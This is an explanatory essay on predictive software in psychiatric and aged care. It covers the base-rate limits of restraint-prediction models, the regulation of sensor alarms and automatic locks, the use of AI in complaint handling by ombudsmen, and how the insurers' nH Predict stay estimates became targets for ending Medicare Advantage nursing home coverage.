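In one study, researchers built a short decision tree for children and adolescents in psychiatric hospitals. It correctly identified 73% of those who needed restraint or seclusion (its sensitivity) and 76% of those who did not (its specificity).

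Suppose a provider uses a tool with these figures on 1,000 people, and staff would restrain 5% of them, or 50. The tool flags 73% of the 50, about 36, and misses the other 14. It also flags 24% of the remaining 950, which is 228. Staff receive 264 flags, and about one in seven is correct.

The 5% is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. The Danish researchers counted 100 restrained patients across 8,869 admissions. MDedge's *Black psychiatric inpatients more likely to be restrained and for longer* reports on a study in which 6.3% of 29,739 American inpatients were restrained. *Prevalence and Predictors of Mechanical Restraint in Involuntary Patients* reports that 14.8% of 81 patients on a Spanish ward were restrained. The table applies the same 73% and 76% to each of these shares and to the one from Chongqing.

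| Group | Share restrained | Correct flags per 1,000 | False flags per 1,000 | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish psychiatric admissions, first three days (Danielsen and colleagues) | 1.1% | 8 | 237 | 1 in 30 |
| The example above | 5% | 36 | 228 | 1 in 7 |
| American psychiatric inpatients (MDedge) | 6.3% | 46 | 225 | 1 in 6 |
| Involuntary patients on a Spanish ward | 14.8% | 108 | 204 | 1 in 3 |
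| Residents of long-term care in Chongqing (Wang and colleagues) | 25.8% | 189 | 178 | 1 in 2 |

A decision tree built for children would not keep its accuracy among 80-year-olds, so the table shows only the effect of the base rate. That effect is perverse, because the software's flags are "right" more often in homes that restrain people more often, and a "right" flag means only that staff would have restrained the person.

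A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more people. At the setting Danielsen and colleagues reported, their model had a sensitivity of 56% and a specificity of 94%. Over all 8,869 admissions, those rates would give 56 correct flags and about 526 false ones, so roughly one flag in ten would be correct. The model would miss 44 of the 100 restrained patients.

The same Danish group later did better on a related problem. In *Predicting involuntary admission following inpatient psychiatric treatment using machine learning*, Perfalk, Damgaard and colleagues (2024) trained a model to predict at discharge whether a patient will be admitted involuntarily within six months. According to Aarhus University's *Artificial intelligence can predict involuntary admission and pave the way for prevention*, this happens to about 36 of every 100 people the model flags and about three of every 100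 it rates as low risk. The low-risk group is so much larger that the model must miss most of the people who are later admitted involuntarily.

Whether it is acceptable for only one flag in seven to be correct depends on what happens to the other six people. If a nurse sits with them for ten minutes, they lose nothing and may enjoy the company. If the software locks their doors, 228 people lose their freedom of movement for no reason. Repeated scoring makes this worse, because a 40-bed home that scored everyone daily at a specificity of 76% would get about nine false flags every day.

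### How a response can make the prediction come true

A high score can change how staff behave before the person has done anything. Suppose the score rises for Mr Brown, who has Alzheimer's disease. Two carers go to his room instead of one, talk less than usual and want him to sit down. He may well find this frightening and push one of them away, and the incident record will then support the prediction. If the door locks instead, he may bang on it, and staff will record agitation.

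Studies on past records cannot show how often this would happen, but they do suggest that patients who are restrained once tend to be restrained again. *CARE-ML*, a software package Brødbæk and Kolding wrote for their master's thesis, built on the Danish restraint model. In their data, only about 12% of the admissions that involved coercion had a single instance of restraint. Persistent illness may explain much of the repetition, and so may staff who restrain a patient more readily the second time. A model trained on this pattern cannot tell the two apart.

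PRIME shows how the effect could get into the software itself. Its most important clinical variables were length of stay, past incidents and events in the previous 24 hours. When it makes live predictions, it also uses each day's output as an input for the next day. A high score on Monday could therefore help keep Tuesday's score high, even if Monday was quiet.

Automatic locking also removes the evidence about whether locking was necessary. When a tool only gives advice, staff can notice a false alarm because the resident has an ordinary evening. Once the door locks, an ordinary evening looks like a success whether or not Mr Brown would have hit anyone. The provider could truthfully report that violence had fallen without knowing how many people it had confined by mistake.

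The models also leave out the cause of the behaviour, which a behaviour support plan has to address. *Functional, Contextual, and Interventional Drivers of Formal Coercion in Acute Mental Health* criticises earlier restraint models, including the Danish and Chinese ones, for this. In the decision tree for children, for example, an 11-year-old with attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder and no depressive or bipolar diagnosis has the characteristics associated with restraint before he has done anything on the ward. Perhaps Mr Brown hits people who sit in his chair. A score that rates him as dangerous tonight would not help staff find that out, and moving the chair might solve the problem.

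Software that works in one place may also do worse elsewhere. Menger, Spruit and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Learning Approach to Inpatient Violence Risk Assessment*, trained models on clinical notes at two Dutch psychiatric institutions. The models had AUCs of 0.797 and 0.764 where they were trained, and significantly lower AUCs when each was tested at the other institution. A care home that buys a tool trained on hospital patients should expect a similar drop, and might have too few incidents of its own to measure it.

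### Doors that lock and alarms that call staff

When a score controls a lock, no person checks the prediction before the restraint happens. Under Australian aged care rules, locking Mr Brown's corridor to influence his behaviour would be environmental restraint, or seclusion if he were alone and could not get out. The rules require assessment, gentler alternatives and consent, which would all have to happen in advance because there is no time for them just before the door locks.

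People can decide on a fixed arrangement in advance. For example, a nurse assesses Mr Brown, the substitute decision-maker agrees that the courtyard door may lock between 10 pm and 6 am, and the behaviour support plan records why. A timer then turns the bolt, but people have made the decision. If the plan instead let the door lock "whenever the score is high", the software would be deciding each night whether restraint was necessary. The emergency exception does not fit that arrangement well either, because it assumes that a member of staff has seen the emergency.

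Alarms are harder to classify because a person still responds to them. The most detailed Australian guidance comes from disability services and differs by jurisdiction.

*Surveillance technology*, a plain-language guide from the NDIS Commission, the national disability regulator, focuses on whether the technology stops someone from doing what they want. An alarm that a provider uses to stop a person leaving their room or taking food from the fridge is a regulated restrictive practice. An alarm that tells staff when someone at risk of falling has got out of bed is not, because the person can still get up.

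The Western Australian Government's *Surveillance and restrictive practice* (2026) takes the view that surveillance is not itself a restrictive practice but often makes one possible. One of its examples is a sensor on a front door that alerts staff so that they can talk a person into going back inside. It suggests four questions for deciding whether surveillance amounts to environmental restraint:

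- Is the provider using it because of the person's behaviour?
- Does the person act differently because of it?
- Does it keep the person from things or places?
- Does it feel restrictive to the person?

The second question covers something that a test based on locked doors would miss. The guidance gives the example of a person who stays away from an adult shop because they know someone is tracking them. It also accepts that surveillance can let a person do more by making it safer for them to explore.

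Under the South Australian Government's *Restrictive practices in and around the home*, sensor mats, alarms and listening devices are not restrictive practices, although a staff response that restrains the person needs authorisation. The Tasmanian Government (2025), by contrast, regards surveillance technology as a likely restrictive practice if its purpose is to monitor or modify behaviour. A provider that installs the same sensors in both states to track a resident's wandering could need authorisation in Tasmania but not in South Australia.

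South Australia's approach focuses on what staff do, which seems right for a simple alarm. A bedside mat that summons a carer to help a woman to the toilet gives her more freedom. If the carer puts her back to bed every time instead, she is under restraint, and the mat makes that restraint reliable. The approach works less well when software chooses the response, for example by sending two carers and a message that reads "high risk of assault". Under the South Australian test, only the carers' actions would count, although the message may have largely determined them.

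Devices can also fail because of flat batteries, breakages or people moving the sensor, according to the NDIS Commission. It warns that staff may ignore repeated false alarms, and they probably would with nine false flags a day. The Commission tells providers not to replace workers with surveillance technology, not to put cameras in bedrooms or bathrooms, and to check often whether the person still needs the device. Both the Commission and the Western Australian Government consider the evidence of benefit weak.

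### People misuse restraint too

This matters mainly because people may restrain others when they don't have to, as the American study that MDedge describes suggests. Among its 29,739 adolescent and adult inpatients, the odds of restraint were 85% higher for Black patients and 36% higher for multiracial patients than for white patients, after the researchers adjusted for aggression using scores on the DASA checklist at admission. Patients with lower DASA scores also tended to spend longer under restraint, the opposite of what one would expect if restraint depended only on danger. The researchers could not account for the severity of patients' symptoms or for substance use, so some of the gap may have other causes.

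Australian aged care seems to have its own problems with restraint, since the regulator has to correct myths about it in training material. Restraint can also injure people. *Investigating the association of mechanical restraint with somatic harmful outcomes* (2024), a study of Danish national registers, found a small absolute increase in the risk of physical harm after mechanical restraint. Its authors thought the relative increase was important because less restrictive alternatives exist.

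Software that decided on restraint would replace decisions that are already biased and sometimes unlawful. It would also be easier to audit in one respect. The CAMH researchers could work out the model's false positive rate for every group before anyone used it, and a hospital could refuse to install it. No hospital can test a new nurse that way. But a model with the same prejudice as a nurse would affect more patients, because it would score every patient every day, while the nurse works only some of the shifts on one ward.

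The better comparison is with a nurse who can see a score and is free to reject it. The nurse then has the software's information and can still ask about the chair. This works only if the nurse actually rejects some scores, but people often defer to a machine's output.

### Using prediction to restrain people less

The people who build these models mostly want to prevent restraint. The paper on the children's decision tree recommends checking for the risk factors on admission and writing help into the child's treatment plan. In 2019 Aarhus University reported that one researcher hoped the Danish results would lead to an automatic warning system for finding patients who could benefit from more intensive treatment.

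That system has been slow to arrive. Brødbæk and Kolding extended the work to predict physical, chemical or mechanical restraint within the next 48 hours, and noted that restraint in Danish psychiatric units had been rising despite national aims to reduce it. In November 2024, Perfalk and colleagues wrote that the group was still putting a decision support tool based on the 2019 model into clinical practice. Dolatabadi and colleagues wrote in 2026 that a live pilot was the next step for PRIME, and that no machine-learning alert system was in use in mental health care, which, if correct, means the Danish model has not yet prevented or caused any restraint.

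The evidence from working wards concerns people using structured methods. *Effects of implementing the Short-Term Assessment of Risk and Treatability* (2022) studied an assessment that covers a patient's strengths as well as their risks. Inpatients in a Danish forensic unit were significantly less likely to be mechanically restrained in periods when staff used the assessment. This is encouraging for prediction in general, although changes in staff, patients or policy between periods may have contributed to the difference. Daguman, Yoxall and colleagues (2025) report in *Maximising relational capabilities and minimising restrictive practices in acute mental health units* that other research on risk assessment has had mixed results.

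Their own study tested de-escalation without any prediction software. Three acute mental health units in New South Wales trained their nurses in a four-step way of responding to distress, and from the third month held monthly meetings to review how staff had handled difficult moments. Over a year, these units had 35% fewer seclusions, physical restraints and as-needed injections of sedating or other psychotropic drugs, combined, than three comparison units. The researchers found no sign that staff had swapped one form of coercion for another.

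The study was not randomised. Units volunteered and were chosen partly for their readiness, so their nurses may have been keener than most. Statistical weighting can correct for measured differences between the units but not for enthusiasm. The rates within the trained units also went up and down during the year, and the researchers call the results mixed. The Spanish ward also used structured de-escalation and kept its doors open. Its researchers consider 14.8% low for a group of only involuntary patients, but they had no comparison ward.

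Daguman and colleagues trained all the participating nurses, so nobody had to predict which patient would become distressed. Prediction would be useful only if there were too little skilled help for everyone and the scores identified the right people to receive it. With only one flag in seven correct, a short-staffed home would give most of that help to people who would not have been restrained.

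## What can go wrong when software decides complaints?

Unjustified restraint may come to light only because somebody complains. For example, a daughter might find finger-shaped bruises on her father's forearm. She was not in the room when staff washed him, and he may not be able to describe what happened. If software mishandles her complaint, probably nobody will look into whether he was restrained.

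Someone has to receive her complaint, sort it by severity, investigate, judge whether to uphold it, reply and close the file. Later, someone may compare it with other complaints and learn from them. Software already helps with most of this work, and complaint bodies have good reason to want more help. Complaints about adult social care in England rose 22% last year (LocalGov, 2026). American state agencies received more than 107,000 complaints about nursing homes in fiscal 2024, with no increase in funding since 2019, according to *Complaints against hospitals grow 79% in 5 years* (Becker's Hospital Review).

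There is little evidence from care services. Regulators and ombudsmen (independent bodies that take complaints people could not settle with the provider or public office) have published what they let AI do, but rarely how often it makes mistakes. Information about care homes' own tools is even harder to find. Most of the harms in this section are therefore ones that software could plausibly cause, and the documented failures are mostly by people.

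### Receiving complaints

The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman, which handles care complaints in England, has an AI assistant on its website. People can ask it how to complain and what the office can look into, according to *Introducing the new virtual assistant*. A wrong answer would leave almost no record. If the assistant wrongly told the daughter that the ombudsman did not cover privately run homes, she might give up, and there would be no complaint for anyone to review.

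Other uses are easier to check. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *AI Transparency Statement* explains that the office, which handles complaints about Australian federal agencies, uses AI to copy details from letters and emails into its forms, and that an officer must confirm them. South Australia's energy and water ombudsman uses AI to ask follow-up questions when an online complaint is unclear, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Statement*. A care regulator could use the same feature to ask the daughter when she last saw her father's arm without bruises.

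Judging a caller's mood is riskier. In February, the NDIS Commission's *Artificial intelligence (AI) transparency statement* (2026) listed phone software that transcribes calls and assesses "customer sentiment". A later copy kept by ANU Cybernetics, at the Australian National University, lists only text-to-speech, so the regulator may have dropped the rest. Apparent mood is a poor guide in care because a resident who is afraid of the carer beside her may sound content.

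Software can also help people write a complaint. Ombudsman Western Australia tells agencies in *AI in complaints* (2026) that this helps vulnerable people put their complaint into words. In *Using AI to write complaints* (2026), however, it says it prefers people's own words and offers help by phone. The law firm Sharpe Pritchard warns in Local Government Lawyer that AI may merge separate incidents into one or invent statements. If the daughter's chatbot moved the rough wash to a day when the carer was off duty, the manager would have an easy reason to reject the rest of her complaint. The help is probably still worth that risk for someone who would otherwise say nothing.

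### Sorting by severity

The Commonwealth Ombudsman uses AI summaries to find the right team for each complaint and pick out urgent ones, but bars staff from using the summaries to decide what action to take. The NDIS Commission planned to have a language model tag complaints with signs of risk, such as an injury or the involvement of a child, and with the names of providers and workers. The model makes no recommendations about regulatory action.

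A summary or tag can still determine what staff notice. Suppose the daughter writes three paragraphs about a lost hearing aid and a rude carer, and mentions the bruises in her last sentence. The summary "Lost property and staff attitude" would cover most of her letter, but it would put an allegation of abuse in the queue for service issues. By the time someone read the whole letter, the bruises could have faded, and the same carer might have gone on washing her father every morning.

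Two health care studies suggest how software could miss part of a complaint. *Classifying Patient Complaints Using Artificial Intelligence–Powered Large Language Models* tested models on only the first 3,000 characters of each of 1,816 patient complaints, which cut short about 47 of them. Current models can read far longer texts, so this problem is avoidable. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) concerns a subtler failure, in which models fix on the first problem a patient reports and do not take proper account of what emerges later. That study is about medical triage, so it is only an analogy.

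An allegation from a resident with dementia may not look like one. She might say that she doesn't want "the cold lady" in the mornings, or that her brother, who died years ago, hurt her wrist. Software could easily mark this as confusion and give it low priority. A busy call handler could do the same, and a good language model might do better than the call handler. But neither can tell from the words alone what she means. Someone who knows her might remember that she started saying it the week a new carer arrived.

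Mistakes in sorting matter because most complaints are never investigated. In 2024–25 the English care ombudsman decided 3,008 complaints about adult care and investigated 907 of them (Wired-Gov, 2025). SPSO's *Statistics 2025-26* shows that Scotland's public services ombudsman closed 6,075 complaints of all kinds that year, 163 of them after a full investigation. Many of the rest were probably premature or outside the ombudsman's powers. The Scottish ombudsman fully or partly upheld 81% of the complaints it investigated in full. This could mean that staff choose the right complaints to investigate, or that they leave out others they would also have upheld.

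The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman (PHSO), which covers the NHS in England and UK government departments, scores complaints out of 10 and does not investigate those that score too low. Its chief executive explained the system to MPs in the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee's *The work and performance of the PHSO* (2026). Staff consider how severe the injustice was, whether it was linked to something like disability, and whether it raises a public or systemic issue. A complaint needed a score of three in April 2025, but demand then rose and the threshold became four from November. In February 2026 the office considered raising it to five but decided not to. Her example of a four was a son's complaint that a hospital had discharged his mother with a kidney tumour and that she later died without proper monitoring. She agreed that the office might investigate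 a complaint now and turn the same one away six months later.

The MPs described caseworkers giving these scores, and nothing in the discussion suggested that software did so. But the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) ethics and transparency policy* (2026) rules out decisions by AI only after a complaint has passed triage. It leaves room for automated decisions at triage, with human review as a safeguard. If software did the scoring, an error of one point could end a complaint about a death.

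### Investigating and judging

Complaint bodies are firmest that people should make the final judgement. The UK's financial ombudsman promises in *Embracing AI's transformational impact on consumer complaints* never to use AI to replace its experts' judgement. Its Australian counterpart has also ruled out AI decisions, according to Insurance News' *Ombudsman 'will never use AI' for dispute rulings*. Australia's aged care regulator lets staff ask AI to summarise evidence and recommend a course of action, but staff must make the final decision.

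A person could accept every such recommendation without checking it, and checking is especially important in care. SecurityBrief UK's *Ombuds Group adopts Ctrl AI for dispute resolution* (2026) describes a British body that has adopted AI for disputes about furniture, rail travel and other consumer services. In a dispute about a sofa, most of the evidence is an order, some photographs and a few emails, all of which software can read. In the case of the bruised father, the carer accused of hurting him probably wrote the notes for that morning. Software might summarise them as "resident agitated during wash, reassured, no injury seen". That could be an accurate summary of one side's account, but the carer's colleagues and the father might give a different one.

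The risk is greater if the tool belongs to the home. The home would choose the categories and the supplier, and a supplier might lose customers if its software often decided against them. A manager who judges her own staff also has a conflict of interest, but families know this and can allow for it, whereas they may assume a computer's verdict is independent.

People also get these investigations badly wrong. Local Government Lawyer's *Council conducted "inadequate" and "biased" safeguarding investigation, Ombudsman finds* describes how Cornwall Council investigated a man for financially abusing his mother. The council later agreed to erase any finding against him from its records. Caring Times' *Provider failed to respond properly to family's complaint* describes a case much closer to the daughter's, which went better. Care UK investigated an allegation that a carer had treated a woman roughly,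 and the carer lost their job. The ombudsman considered that investigation robust but criticised Care UK for replying slowly to the woman's son and not always addressing the points he raised.

Families cannot count on an outside body to investigate again. In *Care UK Community Partnerships Ltd (25 025 244)* (July 2026), the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman declined to investigate a woman's complaint about her late father's care home because it could not add to the company's own investigation and the council had offered a suitable remedy. Declining to repeat an investigation saves everyone time if the provider's staff did the work, but the ombudsman would need some way to tell if they had only forwarded a software summary.

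### Replying and closing

*Performance of Large Language Models in Patient Complaint Resolution* tested ChatGPT on real complaint emails from a Singapore hospital, asking it to reply as a patient relations manager in 250 or 350 words. Language models write this kind of letter well. But a complainant's email does not contain the results of an investigation, so a reply based on it alone can apologise and promise improvements but cannot honestly explain what happened. In the past, a family might have realised from a vague or clumsy letter that nobody had looked into their complaint, but a fluent reply that answers each point in order could persuade them that somebody had.

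The Commonwealth Ombudsman avoids this by having officers write everything it sends people about their complaints. Australia's tax ombudsman uses AI in complaints only to tell people how their case is progressing, according to ANU Cybernetics' *Inspector-General of Taxation and Taxation Ombudsman* (2026). An error in a progress update is a nuisance, but staff can correct it the next day.

Closing a complaint can take away a person's rights. The Aged Care Quality and Safety Commission may close a complaint after repeated failed attempts to reach the complainant. Software could easily count those attempts, but it would close the daughter's complaint while she was at her father's hospital bedside. The Commission can also close a complaint as frivolous, vexatious or made in bad faith, and the complainant then cannot ask for reconsideration. Software that judged by tone and length might put many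 AI-written complaints in this group. The PHSO's chief executive told MPs that caseworkers sometimes receive a 20-page challenge half an hour after rejecting a complaint, often citing irrelevant law. The sender may still have a genuine grievance.

### Fear of reprisal

In the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *Faith Home Care Ltd (25 001 551)*, a man kept asking a home care company to train its carers and disputed its bill. The company said it would end the care if he did not pay, and the next day it confirmed that he had 14 days to find another provider. The unpaid bill is an obvious possible reason, so the case does not prove that the company was punishing him for complaining. But another family who heard about it might decide not to complain.

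Residents who would rather confide in software than in a person still need to trust whoever runs it. A complaints tool on the home's own tablet could record who used it and when. A summary that mentions "the daughter who visits on Tuesdays" would identify her to the staff even without her name. The Australian regulator will keep a complainant's identity from the provider on request, so someone has to check what the software passes on to the provider.

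Frightened people also withdraw complaints. The regulator can still act on the risks in a withdrawn complaint, but software that automatically closed it would miss them. A member of staff could ask the daughter why she had changed her mind.

### Finding patterns and raising alarms

Software has a clear advantage when the evidence is spread across many complaints. Suppose six families complain to one home over eight months, each about a small bruise after a morning wash. Each time, whichever manager is on duty accepts an innocent explanation. Software could compare the complaints with the staff rota and find that the same carer worked on all six mornings.

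How much this means depends on how often she works. If she had nothing to do with the bruises and worked five mornings a week, there would still be about a one in eight chance that she was on duty for all six. If she worked two mornings a week, the chance would be about one in 1,800. Either result is a reason to look again at the six complaints, and the second is a very strong one, but neither shows what happened to the daughter's father.

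The Aged Care Quality and Safety Commission's *Digital and Data Strategy 2026–2029* sets out plans to combine complaints with incidents, audits and other data to identify high-risk providers. Complaint data can be wrong. After a change of system in July 2025, the US government's public website for comparing nursing homes began to count duplicate and unverified allegations, according to LeadingAge's *CMS Addressing Data Issues on Nursing Home Care Compare*. Officials decided to remove the totals. Complaints that were never made are harder to correct for. Eichler (2025), in *Call for overhaul of adult care complaints system*, reports that people who pay for their own care make up about 23% of care users in England but complain disproportionately little. A home whose residents are too frightened or isolated to complain could look like one of the safest.

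Even software that can raise a complaint's priority but never lower it can delay other urgent complaints when staff are limited. Suppose a team can start ten investigations this week and its staff have chosen ten urgent complaints. Software then marks 15 more as urgent. If the team treats all 25 alike, about six of the original ten will have to wait. The staff's choices need to keep their places, with extra capacity for the software's additions. Sometimes a fixed rule is enough to set a complaint's priority. The Minnesota Department of Health (2026) gives its most urgent priority to every complaint that a nursing home discharged a resident to an unsafe setting.

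### Which steps need a person

| Step | What software can do alone | What needs a person |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving | Take the complaint and ask for missing details | Telling someone that they cannot complain |
| Sorting | Raise the priority | Giving a complaint low priority or taking it no further |
| Investigating | Search and organise records | Interviews, visits and deciding what evidence is missing |
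| Judging | Grant a small remedy that the person asked for | Rejecting a complaint, or making any finding about a worker |
| Replying | Send acknowledgements and progress updates | Any statement about what happened |
| Closing | Remind staff of deadlines | Every closure that the complainant has not agreed to |
| Learning from patterns | Find them | Deciding what they mean and what to do |

Complaint bodies are more likely to call the requirement for a person to read complaints before giving them low priority unaffordable than any other. The English ombudsman received 27,625 complaints about all local services last year, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Ombudsman calls devolution and reorganisation "once-in-a-generation" chance to fix public services*. Reading them all at ten minutes each would take about 4,600 hours, the work of roughly three full-time staff. Software could flag the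 urgent ones in the meantime, so the daughter would not have to wait for someone to reach her letter.

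## What happened when a prediction set the end of nursing home care?

In the United States, a care placement can end in three ways, each under different rules. A nursing home can discharge a resident, but only on the grounds and with the notice that federal law requires. A hospital can move a patient to a nursing home or back to their own house. An insurer can stop paying, in which case the resident can stay if the family can find the money. Nursing home discharge law covers only the first of these, but it can later apply to a resident whose insurer has stopped paying, because an unpaid bill is a ground for discharge. By then the dispute is about money, and whether the resident still needs care has little bearing on it.

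The best-documented use of prediction is by insurers that run Medicare Advantage, the private plans that more than 30 million Americans have instead of traditional Medicare. Traditional Medicare typically covers up to 100 days in a nursing home after a three-day hospital stay if the patient needs daily skilled care. Medicare Advantage plans must cover the same care, but the government pays them a fixed amount per member, so they save money when a stay is short.

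### How nH Predict estimates a stay

nH Predict is a tool from naviHealth, a company that manages care after hospital for insurers. UnitedHealth Group, which owns the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, bought naviHealth in 2020. Ross and Herman (2023), in a series for the health news site STAT, describe how the tool works:

1. A case manager enters the patient's diagnosis, other illnesses, age and living situation, and answers questions such as how much help the patient needs to reach the toilet.
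2. The software finds similar patients in a database of about six million people.
3. From what happened to them, it estimates how much therapy the patient will need, how long they will stay and when they will leave.

The estimate for Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, was 16.6 days of nursing home care. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, a naviHealth client, stopped paying on day 17. According to her medical notes, she could not dress, use the bathroom or push a walker without help. More than a year later, a federal judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative". By then she had spent her life savings and enrolled in Medicaid, the programme for people with little money.

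Even a very good estimate of how long a patient will stay is a poor cut-off for care. If half of similar patients stayed longer than the estimate, ending everyone's care on that day could be too early for up to half of them. Past stays are also an imperfect guide to need. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies algorithmic bias, told Ross and Herman that the length of a stay depends partly on family support, the patient's home and what they can afford. Just as the restraint models reflected the habits of staff, nH Predict's estimates reflect when people left, and some left because they ran out of money. If the database includes stays that naviHealth cut short, later estimates will be shorter too.

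NaviHealth had published no study of how well the tool performed in practice. Several former employees still found it useful for understanding what a patient was likely to need, and objected only to how managers applied it. Overlong stays were also a real problem. For decades, nursing homes had made money by keeping patients as long as possible, and sometimes billed Medicare for unnecessary care. Most patients would rather be at home, where they are also less likely to catch an infection.

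### How the estimate became a target

According to internal documents that Ross and Herman obtained, naviHealth told case managers in 2022 to keep their patients' stays within 3% of the length that nH Predict estimated. For 2023, it narrowed the target to less than 1%.

The company measured this across each case manager's patients together. If the tool allotted ten patients 100 days, they could use no more than 101 between them. LeadingAge, which represents nursing homes, told the Senate about a patient whose estimate was 13.2 days but who was prescribed intravenous drugs for another 16 days. If the plan had covered those days, a case manager with ten patients, including this one, would have needed the other nine to leave a total of 15 days early.

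Training material told case managers to mention the tentative date on their first visit, so that a later refusal to pay would not surprise the patient. If a nursing home argued that someone was not safe to leave, the material suggested replying that the estimate already allowed for severity and asking, "Why would this patient be any different?" Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said that naviHealth fired her for missing her goals, including the one for length of stay, and for filing documents late.

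Case managers could recommend refusing payment, but one of naviHealth's doctors had to make the decision. In 2021, staff in at least two states complained that doctors were ending payment for patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor replied that one of these doctors "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". NaviHealth told the reporters that it was unaware of such complaints and that it trains its doctors to read the whole file.

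UnitedHealth rejects the claim that it used the tool to deny care. It told Ross and Herman that the 1% target was one of several measures, was based on company-wide data, and was not applied by managers to individual patients. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), a court filing, gives the company's fullest account. According to the filing, about 2,000 care coordinators (nurses, therapists and similar professionals) may approve care but not deny it. Only the 122 or so medical directors, all physicians, may deny care, and they apply Medicare's criteria without relying on nH Predict. UnitedHealth says coordinators use the tool to plan for the patient's return home, for example by ordering safety equipment.

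Coordinators also use the estimate to help set the date on which they will review whether the patient still needs care. This matters even if everything else in the filing is true, because at the review a coordinator either extends the stay or sends the case to a doctor who can end it. An early estimate brings that review forward. The coordinator may choose another date, but Ross and Herman's sources describe managers questioning staff who kept departing from the estimate.

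### What families had to do

When covered care is about to end, the home gives the patient a standard notice. The patient gets a detailed explanation only after appealing. The appeal goes first to an independent reviewer under contract to Medicare, then to the same reviewer again, then to an administrative law judge, and then to the Medicare Appeals Council. The patient can normally go to federal court only after these four stages. Meanwhile, the patient has to pay, go without care, or leave.

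Dolores Millam broke her leg in the summer of 2020, and her doctor told her to keep her weight off it for at least six weeks. Her predicted nursing home stay was 15 days. A few days after those 15 days ended, at four o'clock on a Friday, she received notice that UnitedHealthcare had stopped paying. Staff were still moving her with a mechanical lift. Her daughter made about 100 phone calls and lost the first two appeals, so the family risked having to pay for the rest of her stay. Millam stayed until late October, when the bill had reached almost $40,000. In November a judge ruled that the insurer should pay it all.

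Patients who won an appeal could be refused again. Gary Bent, a retired physics professor recovering from brain surgery, had two refusals reversed in July 2022. A third came a few days later, and he lost that appeal. He went home with a fever, and the next morning he did not recognise his wife. He had bacterial meningitis and spent three weeks in hospital. Nursing home staff might have acted on the fever sooner, though the timing does not prove that a longer stay would have prevented the illness.

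A former case manager told Ross and Herman that her supervisor had her request new medical records as soon as a patient won an appeal, so that the review could start again. NaviHealth explained that a problem that had kept the patient from leaving, such as a missing wheelchair ramp, may since have been fixed, or that it disagreed with the reviewer.

### Denials rose, but the cause is disputed

The Senate's figures cover a different decision, whether a plan will pay for care to start. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), by the majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, compares the share of requests for post-acute care (care in a nursing or rehabilitation facility after a hospital stay) that UnitedHealthcare initially refused in 2019 and 2022.

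| Type of request | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| All care | 7.3% | 7.6% |
| Post-acute care | 8.7% | 22.7% |
| Admission to a skilled nursing facility | 1.4% | 12.6% |

The staff report describes 2022 as the first full year in which naviHealth managed these nursing facility requests for UnitedHealthcare. In a January 2022 slide included in the report, a coordinator "completes nH Predict" to determine the best placement. UnitedHealthcare replied that the slide was wrong if it implied that the tool decided admissions. In its court filing, the company says coordinators have not used nH Predict for any part of these reviews since May 2023, which implies that they used it in some way before then.

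The staff did not claim to have shown that the tool caused the rise, and called the figures troubling whether software or people were responsible. Later data also suggest causes other than the tool. *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*, from Becker's, reports that naviHealth denied 73% of requests for long-term acute care hospitals and 68% of those for inpatient rehabilitation. UnitedHealth says it does not use nH Predict for either type of care.

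Ordinary rules can take as little account of a person's needs as a prediction does. Until November 2023, naviHealth's first-line reviewers could not approve skilled care for most people who already lived in a nursing home. They had to pass the request to a doctor, who usually refused it, according to a current and a former employee. NaviHealth said these cases were complex and needed a doctor. A resident who broke her hip could therefore be less likely to get daily therapy than someone with the same fracture who lived at home.

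### Why a 90% reversal rate is not a 90% error rate

*No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*, an article in the newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, traces the common claim that nH Predict is wrong 90% of the time to a lawsuit against UnitedHealth. The patients who are suing allege that appeals reversed about 90% of denials, and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals. These figures don't show how many of the 9,980 denials that weren't appealed were wrong.

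Better figures come from the inspector general of the US health department, in HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026). In June 2024, 19 insurers denied 12% of requests for admission to a skilled nursing facility. Patients or their providers appealed 18% of those denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of the ones appealed. The calculation for 1,000 denials is:

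- 180 went to appeal, and the insurers reversed 171 of them.
- If every denial that nobody appealed was right, 171 of the 1,000 were wrong, or 17%.
- If every one of them was wrong, the total was 991, or 99%.

The true figure is somewhere in between. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, which would lower it. But some of the sickest patients, who may have the strongest cases, have nobody to appeal for them. A reversal may also mean that the hospital sent a missing document, not that the first reviewer misjudged the evidence.

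None of this measures the error in nH Predict. These decisions were about admission, and they were made a year after UnitedHealth says coordinators stopped using the tool for admission decisions. The error in an estimate of 17 days would also be measured in days. To measure it, researchers would need to know how long patients needed care when nobody was trying to meet the estimate.

The reversal rate is still damning for the insurers, who reversed their own decisions almost every time someone challenged them. The inspector general was concerned about the patients who never appealed. According to the American Hospital Association, reversals were less common for long-term care hospitals, at 36%, and inpatient rehabilitation, at 43%, so insurers do not routinely give way on every appeal.

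In December 2022, a UnitedHealthcare working group discussed using machine learning to identify cases likely to be appealed. According to an email, the aim was to make the correct decision early. But an insurer that took more care only over those cases would reduce its appeals without helping its other patients.

### A lawsuit about a promise

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and other patients sued the company in November 2023 on behalf of everyone whose benefits it had denied through nH Predict.

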